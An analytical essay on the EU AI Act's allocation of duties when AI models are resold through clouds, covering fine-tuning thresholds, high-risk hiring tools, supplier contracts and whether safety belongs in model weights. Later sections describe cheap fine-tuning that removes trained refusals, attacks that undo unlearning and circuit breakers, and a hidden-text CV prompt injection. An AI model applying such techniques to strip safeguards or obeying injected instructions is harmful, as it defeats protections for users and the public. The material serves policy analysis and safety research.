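In distillation, A trains a smaller model on the answers of D's model, so A produces the smaller model's weights. If the smaller model were general-purpose, A would arguably be the provider of a new model rather than a modifier of D's. Under the Commission's counting rules, A could leave out the computing used to train D's model but would normally have to count the computing used to generate the answers. A distilled model could therefore fall below the systemic-risk threshold while keeping much of the original's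 ability.

### A customer that fine-tunes on cloud A

Suppose a bank uploads its 100 million tokens to cloud A. A runs the training on its own servers and keeps the resulting weights as a private version for the bank. The bank never holds the weights, A had no say in choosing the data, and D has no access to the data or the weights.

The Commission addresses this situation only in a footnote, which says that whether the original provider or a downstream company counts as the modifier depends on the case. Control over the weights may be an important factor, for example when a customer fine-tunes a model through an API (a programming interface). On that reasoning, A might be the modifier rather than the bank. For now this makes no practical difference under the model rules, because both are far below the threshold.

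It matters more if the bank uses a fine-tuning service that D runs itself. If control over the weights makes D the modifier, the bank's version is a later stage of D's own model, because a provider never creates a new model by developing its own further. D's duty to assess systemic risk would then extend to the versions its customers make. That seems reasonable, because D can inspect the training data and refuse a job. Cloud A can do the same on its own servers, but nothing in Articles 53 to 55 requires it to.

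### What the line misses

The Commission chose computing power as the measure partly because companies can estimate it easily. It expects a modification above the threshold to change the model noticeably and to use enough data to raise copyright questions. It also reasons that the original provider could not reasonably foresee how such a modification would affect systemic risk. The threshold is relative because fine-tuning on the same data takes more operations on a larger model. A fixed threshold would cover a modification of a large model but miss the same modification of a small one.

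A high threshold also keeps the number of regulated companies manageable. Williams and colleagues report that the number of organisations using Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 to over 18,000 during 2023. If every company that fine-tuned a model became a provider, the AI Office would receive thousands of files about customer-service bots.

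These are good reasons to shift duties after a very large modification, but they don't show that small ones are safe. Cheap fine-tuning can remove a model's trained refusals, sometimes without the customer intending it, and can also make the model more capable. Williams and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Davidson and colleagues of cheap ways to improve a finished model, such as fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools. Most of them raised benchmark scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have. When a method involved fine-tuning, that step typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training. If cost tracks computing, that is less than a thirtieth of the Commission's threshold.

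Those gains came on particular benchmarks, so they don't prove that the models became five times better in general. Better prompts don't change the weights, so no rule about training could cover them. But the central objection still holds, because the effect on safety depends largely on what the training taught, and the amount of computing measures only how much training a company did.

The Commission's argument that D can't be expected to foresee what a huge modification will do also implies that D should anticipate the effects of smaller ones. D can restrict fine-tuning of its closed model through its contract with A. The implication is more awkward for the open-weight model on host C, because D can predict that someone will train the refusals away but can do nothing to stop them after publication.

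Four months before the guidelines appeared, Williams and colleagues considered direct duties for companies that modify models, duties for the original developers to guard against modification, and reliance on guidance and ordinary liability law. They recommend voluntary guidance and, where lawmakers regulate the original developers, rules requiring those developers to add safeguards or limit certain modifications. They would add direct duties only for modifiers who could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. These modifiers might have to test their versions for new dangerous capabilities or report incidents.

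This would be better targeted than a compute threshold, but regulators would have to identify which modifiers are dangerous, and the modifiers may know too little about the original model to test it well. The paper deliberately leaves hosting companies aside and lists Amazon Bedrock and Azure separately from the companies that modify models. Yet when a customer fine-tunes a model on cloud A, A is best placed to check the data and test the result. A duty on A to screen fine-tuning jobs would cover all its customers without turning any of them into a provider.

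### How a high-risk system gets a new provider

This arithmetic does not apply to high-risk systems. Under Article 25(1), in the European Commission's online text with the 2026 amendments, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on one already on the market, substantially modifies such a system and it stays high-risk, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk.

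If a recruitment agency buys H's tool and sells it under its own brand, the agency becomes the tool's provider, even if it hasn't changed the code. Cloud A would also become the provider if it sold the tool in its catalogue as its own product. Although A can relabel D's model without becoming that model's provider, relabelling H's tool would make A responsible for the tool's testing, documentation and conformity assessment. The Act allows A and H to allocate these obligations differently by contract.

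Substantial modification is harder to identify. The Act defines it as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the original conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which the system was assessed. The modified system then needs a new assessment. Under the Blue Guide, the company doesn't have to repeat tests on aspects that the change didn't affect.

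Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, another CERRE paper, gives the example of a retailer that buys a tool assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer later uses it to choose staff for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. Schnurr thinks this is likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider. He finds it harder to decide the case where the retailer only lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's own settings screen, because this changes who gets an interview but not the code or the training data.

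Whether an employer becomes a provider by adjusting the tool's settings depends heavily on what H, the vendor, covered in its original assessment. If H assesthe tool for a wide range of jobs and cut-offs, it has more work at the start, but employers can adjust the settings without becoming providers. If H keeps the assessment narrow, it saves money and shifts the risk of reassessment to employers, who may not know what a conformity assessment is.

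Schnurr proposes that the AI Office decide whether a change is a substantial modification by asking whether it creates new risks through new functions, or significantly affects accuracy, bias or robustness. Lists of examples would help, as they already do for software in medical devices. He says changes to filters and other safeguards may also matter, though the compute test for models cannot detect them. He also suggests checking occasionally whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification.

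Schnurr recommends keeping routine updates outside the rules. CERRE's series received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an interest in that outcome. Even so, his criteria reflect the actual risks better than a compute threshold does, though a company can't calculate in advance whether a change moves the duties, and two authorities might reach different answers.

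### H's hiring tool

Schnurr also discusses a product almost identical to H's. A company sends a job description and a batch of CVs to a general-purpose system through an API and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. He concludes that the company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c) because it has changed the system's purpose. The company hasn't altered any weights, and the one-third threshold is irrelevant.

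His conclusion assumes that the company started from an AI system. If cloud A sells H a general assistant with a chat window and tools, that assumption is correct. If A sells only a plain endpoint, which is probably still just a model, H has built a new system rather than changed the purpose of an existing one, and it is the provider under the Act's ordinary definition. H has the same duties in both cases, but Article 25 entitles it to help from the earlier provider only if there was an earlier system.

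Some employers could end up in H's position by accident. For example, a company might give all its staff a general assistant, which the HR department then uses to summarise CVs and compare candidates, while people still do the ranking. Schnurr considers it unclear whether this changes the assistant's purpose enough to make the employer a provider. A strict reading would turn many employers into providers because of how a few employees use an office tool.

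The company selling the assistant may also take on high-risk duties. According to *Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, from the legal newsletter datalawgy, the Commission's draft counts high-risk uses as part of a system's intended purpose if the provider markets the system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently exclude them. A ban in the terms of service isn't enough if the marketing promotes those uses. If A demonstrated CV screening in its advertising, A could be the provider of a high-risk system before H wrote any code.

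H's tool may also rank the same four hundred applicants differently if D replaces the model with a newer version or A compresses it. H must then work out whether its conformity assessment allowed for the change. Read literally, Article 25(1)(b) might let H argue that A had substantially modified the hiring tool and so become its provider. A could reply that it changed a model used by thousands of customers and had never heard of H's tool. A's answer seems stronger, but the text doesn't settle the point. Schnurr describes a similar problem in a hospital, where an update to one system's risk scores could disrupt the alarms of another system that nobody had changed.

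### What the earlier provider still owes

When a system gets a new provider under Article 25(1), the earlier one stops being the provider of that specific system but must help its successor. Before July 2026, Article 25(2) described this help only in general terms, as necessary information, reasonable technical access and other assistance. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation that amended the Act that month, added specific requirements. According to the official EU text, the earlier provider must, where relevant, supply technical documentation good enough to assess compliance. It must also disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give the new provider targeted access for testing and validation.

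If H builds on A's general assistant, the earlier provider is A. A can explain its filters and how it serves the model, but much of the information H needs is about how D trained and tested the model. If H instead uses an assistant that D operates and cloud B resells, the earlier provider is D, which can supply far more of that information.

The Omnibus kept a large exception, under which an earlier provider owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A could therefore avoid the whole new list by adding one sentence to its terms of service. If H made the change anyway, it would still become the provider, but without A's help. Schnurr points out that nobody has settled where such a restriction must appear, or whether the earlier provider must also enforce it with technical barriers. He also finds no direct duty on a modifier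 to tell the earlier provider about the change, so A might not learn that it owed help until H asked.

### Later dates and missing guidelines

The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the high-risk rules were due to apply. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* calls the new deadlines the most significant change for most businesses. For systems in the uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including H's, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027. For safety parts of regulated products, they apply from 2 August 2028. According to the recitals, the deadlines moved because the technical standards and the national authorities that will enforce the rules were late.

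If H lawfully sells at least one unit of its tool before the rules apply, it can also keep selling the same type without meeting them until the design changes significantly. Such a change is fairly easy to check for in a physical machine, but H's tool runs on a model that D and A can update or retire, and it is unclear whether a new underlying model counts as a change to H's design. If it does, a supplier's decision may end H's exemption.

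The Omnibus also reduced some of the work. Small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger firms, may use a simplified form for their technical documentation. The Act already allowed providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The Omnibus extended this permission, under the same safeguards, to providers of models and to deployers. D could therefore check the model itself for ethnic bias, and an employer could check H's rankings, though the amendment doesn't require either to do so.

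H still lacks official guidance on when a change to its tool would be substantial. Schnurr wrote in June 2026 that the AI Office was preparing guidelines on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the supply chain. The draft guidelines that the Commission published in May instead address which systems are high-risk. Even that draft came months after its original deadline of 2 February, and guidance on the obligations was to follow (Bollard, King and colleagues, *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, 2026). The consultation on the draft ran until 23 July (Osborne Clarke, *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026), and the final version is planned for the end of 2026 (*Draft High-Risk Guidelines*, in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded).

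By early December 2026 the Commission did not appear to have published even a draft on substantial modification. Until it does, H has to decide which changes to its tool and the underlying model to include in its first conformity assessment.

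## What the parties must tell each other and what contracts can shift

H can't complete its conformity assessment from its own records, because D and A hold much of the evidence. The AI Act therefore requires a model's provider to give standard documentation to every company that builds on the model. It also requires anyone who supplies part of a high-risk system to agree in writing with that system's provider on what help to give.

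### What D must document

Article 53(1)(b) requires D's documentation to explain the model's abilities and limits, though D may protect its trade secrets. Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the model's intended tasks, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of weights, the formats and maximum length of inputs and outputs, and the technical means of connecting it to other software. Where relevant, D must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated them.

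Signatories to the Code of Practice fill in its documentation form. They also promise to answer, normally within 14 days, any further questions that companies building on the model need answered to understand it or comply with the Act.

The list includes little of what matters most to H. It omits test results, and H can't tell from the number of weights whether the model marks down applicants who took three years off to raise children. H could argue that the general wording entitles it to any bias tests D has already run, but it would be harder to argue that D must run new ones for hiring. Schnurr calls the Code's form a natural starting point but expects providers of high-risk systems to need more, because the form has to serve every general-purpose model, whatever its use.

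The documentation also describes D's model, not A's service. Suppose A adds a filter against cyberattacks, and it blocks the CV of an applicant who tests bank networks for weaknesses. Article 53 doesn't require A to tell H that the filter exists.

### What H and the employer owe

From December 2027, H must manage risks for as long as the tool is in use, check the data it trains or tests with, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logging and a way for people to oversee the results. The tool must be accurate, robust and secure enough for its purpose. H must give employers instructions that explain what the tool is for, how accurate it is and where it fails.

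Schnurr lists what a supplier might have to contribute to several of these duties. To support H's claims about accuracy, for example, D might report the model's average performance, how much it varies between inputs and over time, what makes it worse, and how D measured these. H can test the finished tool without help, for instance by submitting the same four hundred CVs twice with only the names changed. That would show whether names affect the ranking, but not whether the cause was D's training, A's compressed copy or a badly worded instruction from H.

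Logs raise a similar problem. H has to keep the logs it controls, but as Schnurr points out, a company that calls a model through an API typically can't see the supplier's logs. If an applicant complains about a ranking two months later, H may have the text it sent and the answer it got, but no record of which filters or version of the inference software A was running.

Article 26 gives the employer, as deployer, lighter duties, which concern how it uses the tool. It must follow H's instructions and assign someone with enough training and authority to overrule the tool. Any data it controls, such as the job description, must be relevant and representative enough for the purpose. It must monitor the tool's performance, keep any logs it controls for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. If it uses the tool on its own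 staff, it must inform them and their representatives beforehand.

A rejected applicant may also be entitled to an explanation of the tool's role in the decision. The sentence that H's tool prints beside each name is weak evidence of that role, because the model generates it like any other text and it may not match the real reason the candidate ranked low. The employer will have to ask H, and H may have to ask A or D.

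### The written agreement

Article 25(4) requires H and each company that supplies part of its system to specify in writing what information, technical access and other help H will get. That help must be based on the generally acknowledged state of the art and enable H to comply fully with the Act. Since July 2026 the article has expressly listed an "AI model" among the things supplied, according to the European Commission's text, so D can't argue that the duty covers only tools and services.

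Suppliers of free and open-source tools are exempt, but suppliers of general-purpose models are not. If H used D's open-weight model through host C, a literal reading would require a written agreement between H and D, although D may never have heard of H and earns nothing from it. A small open-source developer could therefore be exempt from the documentation duty in Article 53 and still have to give individual help to parties it doesn't know.

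The article doesn't specify what counts as necessary help. Schnurr sees some value in that flexibility but worries that suppliers who can't tell how much help they will have to give may keep their products out of fields such as medicine. He would limit H to requests that serve a specific legal duty, and would allow broader requests for inputs that do more to shape the system's risks. By that measure, H could ask a lot of D, since the model does the ranking, and much less of the company that converts PDFs to text.

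### Which company H has a contract with

So far H has had a contract with A and none with D, but only some real sales work this way. According to AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock*, AWS sells Alibaba's Qwen models, while Anthropic sells Claude on Bedrock. A customer who uses Claude there accepts Anthropic's commercial terms, and a customer in the European Economic Area contracts with Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, though AWS sends the invoice. If H bought a model this way, it would have one contract with a developer that can't reach the servers and another with the cloud that runs them.

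Microsoft also sells models under more than one kind of contract. Claude in Foundry comes through the Azure Marketplace under Anthropic's terms, but customers contract with Microsoft for the Grok, Llama and Mistral models that Azure sells itself. In Microsoft 365 Copilot, Microsoft's office assistant, Microsoft's product terms also cover Claude, and Anthropic is only a subprocessor, a subcontractor that handles data under Microsoft's oversight. Microsoft dropped an earlier option that let administrators accept Anthropic's terms directly. A sale can also involve an independent reseller, and Google Cloud has separate terms for customers who buy its services that way.

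Resale therefore sometimes removes the contract with the developer, but that contract doesn't help H much. In its August 2025 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic doesn't promise the information or access described in Article 25(4). The customer must answer Anthropic's reasonable questions about who it is and how it uses the model, but Anthropic doesn't promise to answer the customer's. Each side agrees to obey the laws that apply to it, which might give H a contractual claim to documentation that Anthropic already owes under Article 53. H needs a further agreement for anything beyond that.

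### Direct or link by link

Schnurr compares two designs for getting information to H. In the direct design, H makes an agreement with every direct and indirect supplier, including D. In the link-by-link design, H deals only with the companies it buys from, and each of those asks its own suppliers. A would collect from D the information H needed and pass it on.

The wording of Article 25(4) favours the direct design, because it mentions only agreements between H and its suppliers. Schnurr prefers the link-by-link design. He finds some support in recital 88, which refers to inputs that the provider itself incorporates into the system, but his main reasons are practical. H can't sign an agreement with a company it hasn't identified. Suppose H bought an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks in many steps, and the vendor had built it from four smaller agents, each running on a different developer's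 model. H would need five agreements under the direct design but only one under the link-by-link design. If the agent also chose web services to consult while running, H couldn't list its suppliers in advance, and the companies running those services wouldn't know they had become part of a hiring tool. Building on existing contracts avoids many of these problems, and companies that already do business with each other have some reason to cooperate.

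These are good arguments against relying on direct agreements alone. But under the link-by-link design, what H learns depends on A's contract with D, which H can't see. The Act requires A to help H but doesn't require D to help A, because A isn't the provider of a high-risk system. Schnurr concedes that Article 25(4) is "largely silent" about these earlier links and asks for official guidance on them, but guidance can only interpret duties already in the Act. A also has little reason to press D for bias tests that one small customer wants, and if D refuses, A can truthfully tell H that it has passed on everything it has.

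Article 53 fills part of this gap because D owes its documentation directly to H. The parties could sensibly use that route for everything D can write once for all customers, and the chain of contracts for questions about H's particular tool. Schnurr's scheme would allow this. He would have suppliers publish general information, share sensitive or specific details under confidentiality agreements, and give the most sensitive material, such as security weaknesses, to a regulator or a trusted third party. He also wants suppliers to announce important changes without waiting for a request, because H can't ask about an update it hasn't heard of.

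Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*, suggest that an organisation should take on a risk-management task if it has enough information and ability to do it, or substantially more than others in the chain. Under this rule, A would report on its filters and D on its training, regardless of which of them had signed H's contract.

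H also has to give D some information. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that a model's developer can't fully anticipate risks that arise only once someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. D may have tested its model on CVs, but never on comparing four hundred of them at once.

### Suppliers that rule out high-risk use

Schnurr would let suppliers escape Article 25(4) by clearly excluding high-risk use in their terms. The exclusion wouldn't protect a supplier that had a contract concerning the high-risk system if its marketing or the circumstances showed that it knew about the use and accepted it. He argues that without such a rule, duties meant for hiring tools and medical systems would spread to ordinary digital services whose owners don't know where their output ends up.

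That is fair for a search engine but much less convincing for D. D's model does the ranking, and by Schnurr's own measure D should have the most to explain. D could write the exclusion in one sentence, while H would keep all its duties and have less information to meet them with. If D enforced the exclusion and turned hiring companies away, H could at least look for another model. It would be worse if D kept selling to them and refused only to answer their questions. Schnurr's exception for suppliers that knew of the use and accepted it is meant for this case, but H would have to prove both the knowledge and the acceptance.

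The wording of the Act also counts against the proposal. Article 25(2), on systems that get a new provider, contains an exclusion of this kind, but Article 25(4) doesn't. Lawmakers amended both paragraphs in July 2026, a month after Schnurr's paper, and still added no exclusion to Article 25(4). In its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, the Commission is also sceptical of disclaimers. The guidelines cover the classification of systems, not suppliers' duties, but as Gardhouse and colleagues explain, their test is which uses are feasible and foreseeable, and that is easier to prove than what a company knew and accepted.

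Microsoft and Apple are both members of CERRE. Microsoft resells models and would benefit from an easy exclusion, but it also builds products on other companies' models and would suffer if its suppliers used one. Microsoft's interests don't make the proposal wrong, but the companies that would have to work without the missing information, such as H, have less of a voice in the debate.

Sign-up forms might make it easier to prove what a supplier knew. Customers must submit a usage form before they first use Anthropic's models on Bedrock, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock simplifies access with automatic enablement of serverless foundation models* (2025). On Foundry, customers are asked to select their industry when they first deploy Claude, according to Anthropic's instructions. If H wrote "CV screening" on such a form, the company that received it could hardly claim it didn't know. But a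 form from an organisation's main AWS account covers all its other accounts, so a company that signed up for a coding assistant could start ranking job applicants a year later without telling anyone.

### Usage policies, disclaimers and suspension

H usually has to follow the rules of more than one company:

| Route | Contract for the model | Usage rules | Who can suspend H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude on Bedrock | Anthropic; AWS for the service around it | Anthropic's and AWS's | Anthropic or AWS |
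| Qwen on Bedrock | AWS | AWS's, plus Alibaba's licence | AWS |
| Claude in Foundry | Anthropic, through the Azure Marketplace | Anthropic's | Anthropic; Microsoft controls the Azure account |
| Grok or Llama sold by Azure | Microsoft | Microsoft's, plus xAI's or Meta's | Microsoft |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Anthropic; Google for the platform | Anthropic's and Google's | Anthropic or Google |

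Software companies also pass these rules on to their own customers. Hyland's *Additional AI Terms* (2026) refers the company's customers to the terms of AWS and the models' developers. Optro's *AI Acceptable Use Policies* (2026) lists separate policies for Azure OpenAI, Claude, OpenAI and AWS. An employer that buys one hiring tool may therefore have to follow the policies of companies it has never dealt with.

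For some models that Azure sells, the developer can enforce rules against H without a contract between them. Microsoft's terms name xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs as beneficiaries with the right to enforce their own conditions. Black Forest Labs, which makes image models, uses its conditions to shift safety work to customers, who must filter unlawful images or review them before distribution and monitor their own users for abuse. Customers must also give up any claim against the developer over inadequate filtering.

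Developers promise little about how well their models work. Anthropic supplies Claude on Bedrock "as is", doesn't guarantee accurate answers, and leaves customers to judge whether the answers suit their purpose. Anthropic also limits most liability to what the customer paid over the previous twelve months. An archived version of Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* disclaims responsibility for Bedrock and Vertex AI and warns that changes to these platforms may materially affect customers. AWS treats the developers' models as "Third-Party Content". It makes customers responsible for the legality of their use and warns them that its AI services aren't intended for critical systems where a failure could kill or injure someone. If H's rankings suddenly got worse, Anthropic could blame the cloud platform and AWS could blame the model.

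A few clauses conflict with what H has to do. H must test its tool's accuracy and resistance to attack, but Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, forbids customers to use its models for benchmarking, and Mistral's terms on Azure prohibit vulnerability and penetration testing of its products. H can't always test its tool separately from the model. If an applicant hides the words "rank this candidate first" in white text on a CV, the attack works on the tool only if it works on the model. Article 25(4) mentions technical access, so permission for such tests belongs in the written agreement. AWS allows customers to benchmark its services, but those who publish the results must give enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

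Several events outside H's control can cut off its access. Anthropic may suspend a customer if it reasonably believes the customer has broken its rules, if there is a security risk, if the service has become illegal or materially more expensive to provide, or if a vendor has stopped serving Anthropic. It can also end the contract without giving a reason, on 30 days' notice. AWS normally gives two business days' notice before removing content that breaks its terms or suspending the service, but it can act at once against illegal content or threats to its services. Google can suspend a customer's access to Vertex AI, or to all of Google Cloud, for repeated or severe abuse. An employer halfway through a round of hiring could lose the tool because another of H's customers misused it.

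H also has to keep up with changes to the terms. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026), from a service that tracks such documents, counts eight material changes to AWS's service terms in 37 days. One, in June, lets AWS tell Anthropic what metadata accompanies requests from products such as Claude Code, so Anthropic can see which of its products customers use. AWS could already share usage information with developers as long as it left out customers' content. ConductAtlas also found that in September AWS removed a passage requiring users of certain Claude models to consent to their content being sent to Anthropic for abuse detection. The tracked changes concern what Anthropic learns about customers, and none gives H more information about the model.

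### Duties that remain whatever the contract says

Companies can use contracts to divide work and costs, but not to cancel duties they owe to the public. H could get A to promise logs on request, ten days' notice before any change to a filter, and compensation if A broke either promise. If H then sold a tool that didn't meet the Act's requirements because A had broken a promise, the authorities could still order H to correct or withdraw it. H might recover money from A, but H would still be the tool's provider.

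The same applies to the other companies. D can supply its model "as is" but still owes the documentation required by Article 53. An employer can pay H to train its recruiters but must still have a competent person overseeing the tool. Schnurr reads Article 25(4) as equally mandatory for suppliers within its scope, who must help but may negotiate how. The main exception is for relabelled high-risk systems, where the parties may reallocate the provider's obligations.

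H still needs good contracts, because it depends on others for much of its evidence. Schnurr suggests that the parties agree in advance on what happens if a supplier can't or won't provide what H needs, since cooperation is most likely to fail after something has gone wrong. But a start-up that spends a few thousand euros a month with a large cloud will probably lack the bargaining power to change the standard terms. Gardhouse and colleagues cite American experience in which software companies passed risk management on to users who had little practical control. The Act allows the AI Office to publish model contract terms, which would give H better terms to ask for, although their use would be voluntary.

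### Claude in a military system

A developer may not find out what its model did, even when the consequences are grave. In November 2024 Anthropic, AWS and Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments, announced that they would offer Claude to American intelligence and defence agencies through Palantir's platform on AWS. In the war on Iran that began in February 2026, Palantir's Maven system, reportedly running Claude, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

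Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in that strike (The Next Web, *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...*, 2026). Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault (Outlook India, *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, 2026).

The AI Act's information duties would not have helped him. The Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and this use was American in any case. Military secrecy may explain his answer better than resale does, since the Pentagon could have withheld the same facts from a developer that sold to it directly.

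A developer can forbid such uses by contract, as Meta does for the Llama models that Microsoft sells through Azure. But Microsoft deals with those customers, so Meta would learn that one had broken the rule only if Microsoft or someone else told it.

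## Which safety properties have to be in the weights

A refusal trained into a model goes wherever the weights go and works without anyone watching, whereas a ban in a usage policy works only if somebody notices that a customer has broken it. This makes training an appealing way to provide safety when a model has many sellers, although some safety properties can't go into the weights at all, and others are easy to add and almost as easy to remove.

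### The argument for the weights

The case for building safeguards into the weights goes like this:

1. A safeguard outside the weights works only where someone runs it.
2. The developer doesn't run every channel through which people reach the model.
3. For some harms, one unguarded channel is enough.
4. For those harms, then, the safeguard must be in the weights, or the developer must give the weights only to sellers with a duty to run it.

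A filter does nothing on a server where nobody has installed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls it trivial to disable the content filters around an open-weight model. D doesn't run every channel, since A and C operate their own copies. The argument depends mostly on the claim about one unguarded channel.

That claim is true of only some harms. Someone who wants help making a virus more contagious needs just one endpoint that answers. If A and B block the request and C doesn't, the filters on A and B have delayed that person by ten minutes. But when a model marks down job applicants with career gaps, the harm grows with the number of applications, and employers don't look for the most biased endpoint. A fix that covers 90% of the traffic therefore prevents something like 90% of the harm. The argument is a reason for D to put protection against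 the virus request in the weights, but not to do the same for most of what H worries about.

### Sellers bound by conditions

D can control a channel it doesn't run by attaching conditions to access. Anthropic does this for its "Covered Models", the Claude models whose abilities it thinks create elevated risk if misused. *Covered Models*, Anthropic's help page for customers, says "These policies follow the model". By default, traffic storage like that on Bedrock applies on every platform that offers these models, including Google's cloud and Foundry.

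Conditions of this kind are consistent with the argument, since its conclusion already allows for sellers with a duty to run the safeguard. They show that this option is realistic when a developer deals with three large companies that all want to sell its next model. The option is less reliable with a cloud like A, where D has to trust the seller's word that a safeguard is running.

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it can bind almost nobody to its terms. A licence like Moonshot's gives the developer some control over large hosts, but not over a group that downloads the files for an attack.

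### What else is available

A refusal in D's closed model prevents very little if host C already serves a model that gives the same dangerous help. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made this point in *AI safety is not a model property*, a March 2024 essay in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil. They would judge a release by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of existing models and ordinary tools. By that measure, they and their co-authors had found that open models added little risk in automated searches for software flaws but substantial risk in the creation of sexual images of people who hadn't consented.

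The finding on software flaws concerned the models of early 2024 and is now out of date. Anthropic now considers its best model's cybersecurity skills dangerous enough to restrict who may use it without extra safeguards. The method is still sound, but its result depends on when it is applied. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published in October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated how far downloadable models trailed closed ones in this field. On that estimate, a safeguard on a leading closed model gives everyone else about half a year to repair their software before similar abilities are free to download. That delay is valuable, and D's sellers could provide it by running a filter faithfully for six months. A model whose weights are already public needs a more permanent safeguard, because nobody can withdraw the copies.

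### Harm the model can't see

Narayanan and Kapoor's main objection is that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because the harm depends on facts outside the conversation. Their best example is a phishing email, which might tell someone about an urgent deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The text is an ordinary work email, and the model never sees the malicious attachment. A model that reliably refused to write phishing emails would therefore also have to refuse ordinary work emails like this one. Similarly, someone spreading disinformation can ask for accurate summaries of real news stories and add the misleading context afterwards.

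They conclude that defences against misuse belong mainly outside the model, for example in email scanners. They also propose requiring anyone who hosts a model, open or closed, to monitor it for misuse and report what they find. Spotting misuse afterwards is easier than preventing it request by request, because an analyst can look at hundreds of queries from one account and sometimes at the attack itself. This duty would fall on both A and C, unlike the AI Act's duties for models.

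The essay's title is stronger than its text, which allows exceptions. The essay argues that models should refuse to produce child sexual abuse material because it is harmful whatever the user plans to do with it. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argues that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the system or its surroundings, and that blanket statements either way don't help.

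Both sides could probably accept a test based on how much the request itself reveals about the user's intentions. A request for detailed nerve agent instructions reveals a lot, while a request for a polite email about a deadline reveals nothing. The hard cases are in biology because, as Narayanan and Kapoor point out, most of the questions a would-be bioterrorist needs to ask are ones any biotechnology student might ask. A model trained to refuse them all would be useless to the student, and one trained to infer the user's intentions will often be wrong.

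### Refusals that further training can undo

Cheap fine-tuning can remove a trained refusal because training a model to refuse mostly leaves the underlying knowledge in place.

Closed models have this weakness too if their sellers offer fine-tuning. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which researchers cheaply removed the safeguards of an open model and, through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, a closed one. The paper concludes that restricting the publication of weights misses the real problem. This goes too far, because the cloud can screen a customer's fine-tuning job on a closed model and keep a classifier running in front of the result. Nobody else can do either when someone runs a downloaded copy on their own server.

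A more durable safeguard would make the model unable to help with dangerous tasks. Researchers have tried to delete dangerous knowledge from finished models, which is called unlearning, but with poor results. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, the best of these methods resist only several hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, where a step is one small adjustment of the weights after the model processes a batch of text.

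### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried keeping dangerous biology out of the training data. They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on unfiltered text. For the others, software flagged each document that contained at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology. This flagged roughly 8% of the main training data. The strictest version dropped every flagged document. A milder version used a classifier to recheck the documents flagged in the last stage of training and put the harmless ones back. Even with the classifier, filtering took less than 1% as much computing as training.

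The team measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on subjects close to bioweapons. But someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and built a second version that scores each answer separately. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects didn't drop.

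The team then tried to teach the models what the filter had removed, using about 300 million tokens of scientific text on the same subjects. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by the best existing methods. The bank that fine-tuned on cloud A used a third as much text, though on a far larger model. The attack used only about 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training, so an attacker could train much longer and stay well below the Commission's one-third threshold.

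Fine-tuning without harmful intent may matter more for ordinary resale. The main rival method, circuit breaking, retrains a finished model so that dangerous text scrambles its internal processing. It quickly stopped working when the team trained the models further on encyclopedia text with nothing dangerous in it. After the same training, the filtered models still lacked the dangerous knowledge. A bank could therefore unknowingly remove a circuit-breaking safeguard by training the model on mortgage information.

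### Limits of filtering

O'Brien and colleagues don't think 10,000 steps is very much. Anyone able to run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect the shortage of good training material to be a bigger obstacle, since WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make and contain only harmless stand-ins for dangerous material. Nobody knows how much effort it would take to collect dangerous material, or how well training on it would work.

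A filtered model can also use information that someone gives it. On 1,000 questions written from biology abstracts, the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. A host that adds web search to a filtered model may therefore restore part of what the developer left out, although a person who can search for a paper could also read it themselves. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the supplied abstracts in this way. No defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied documents together.

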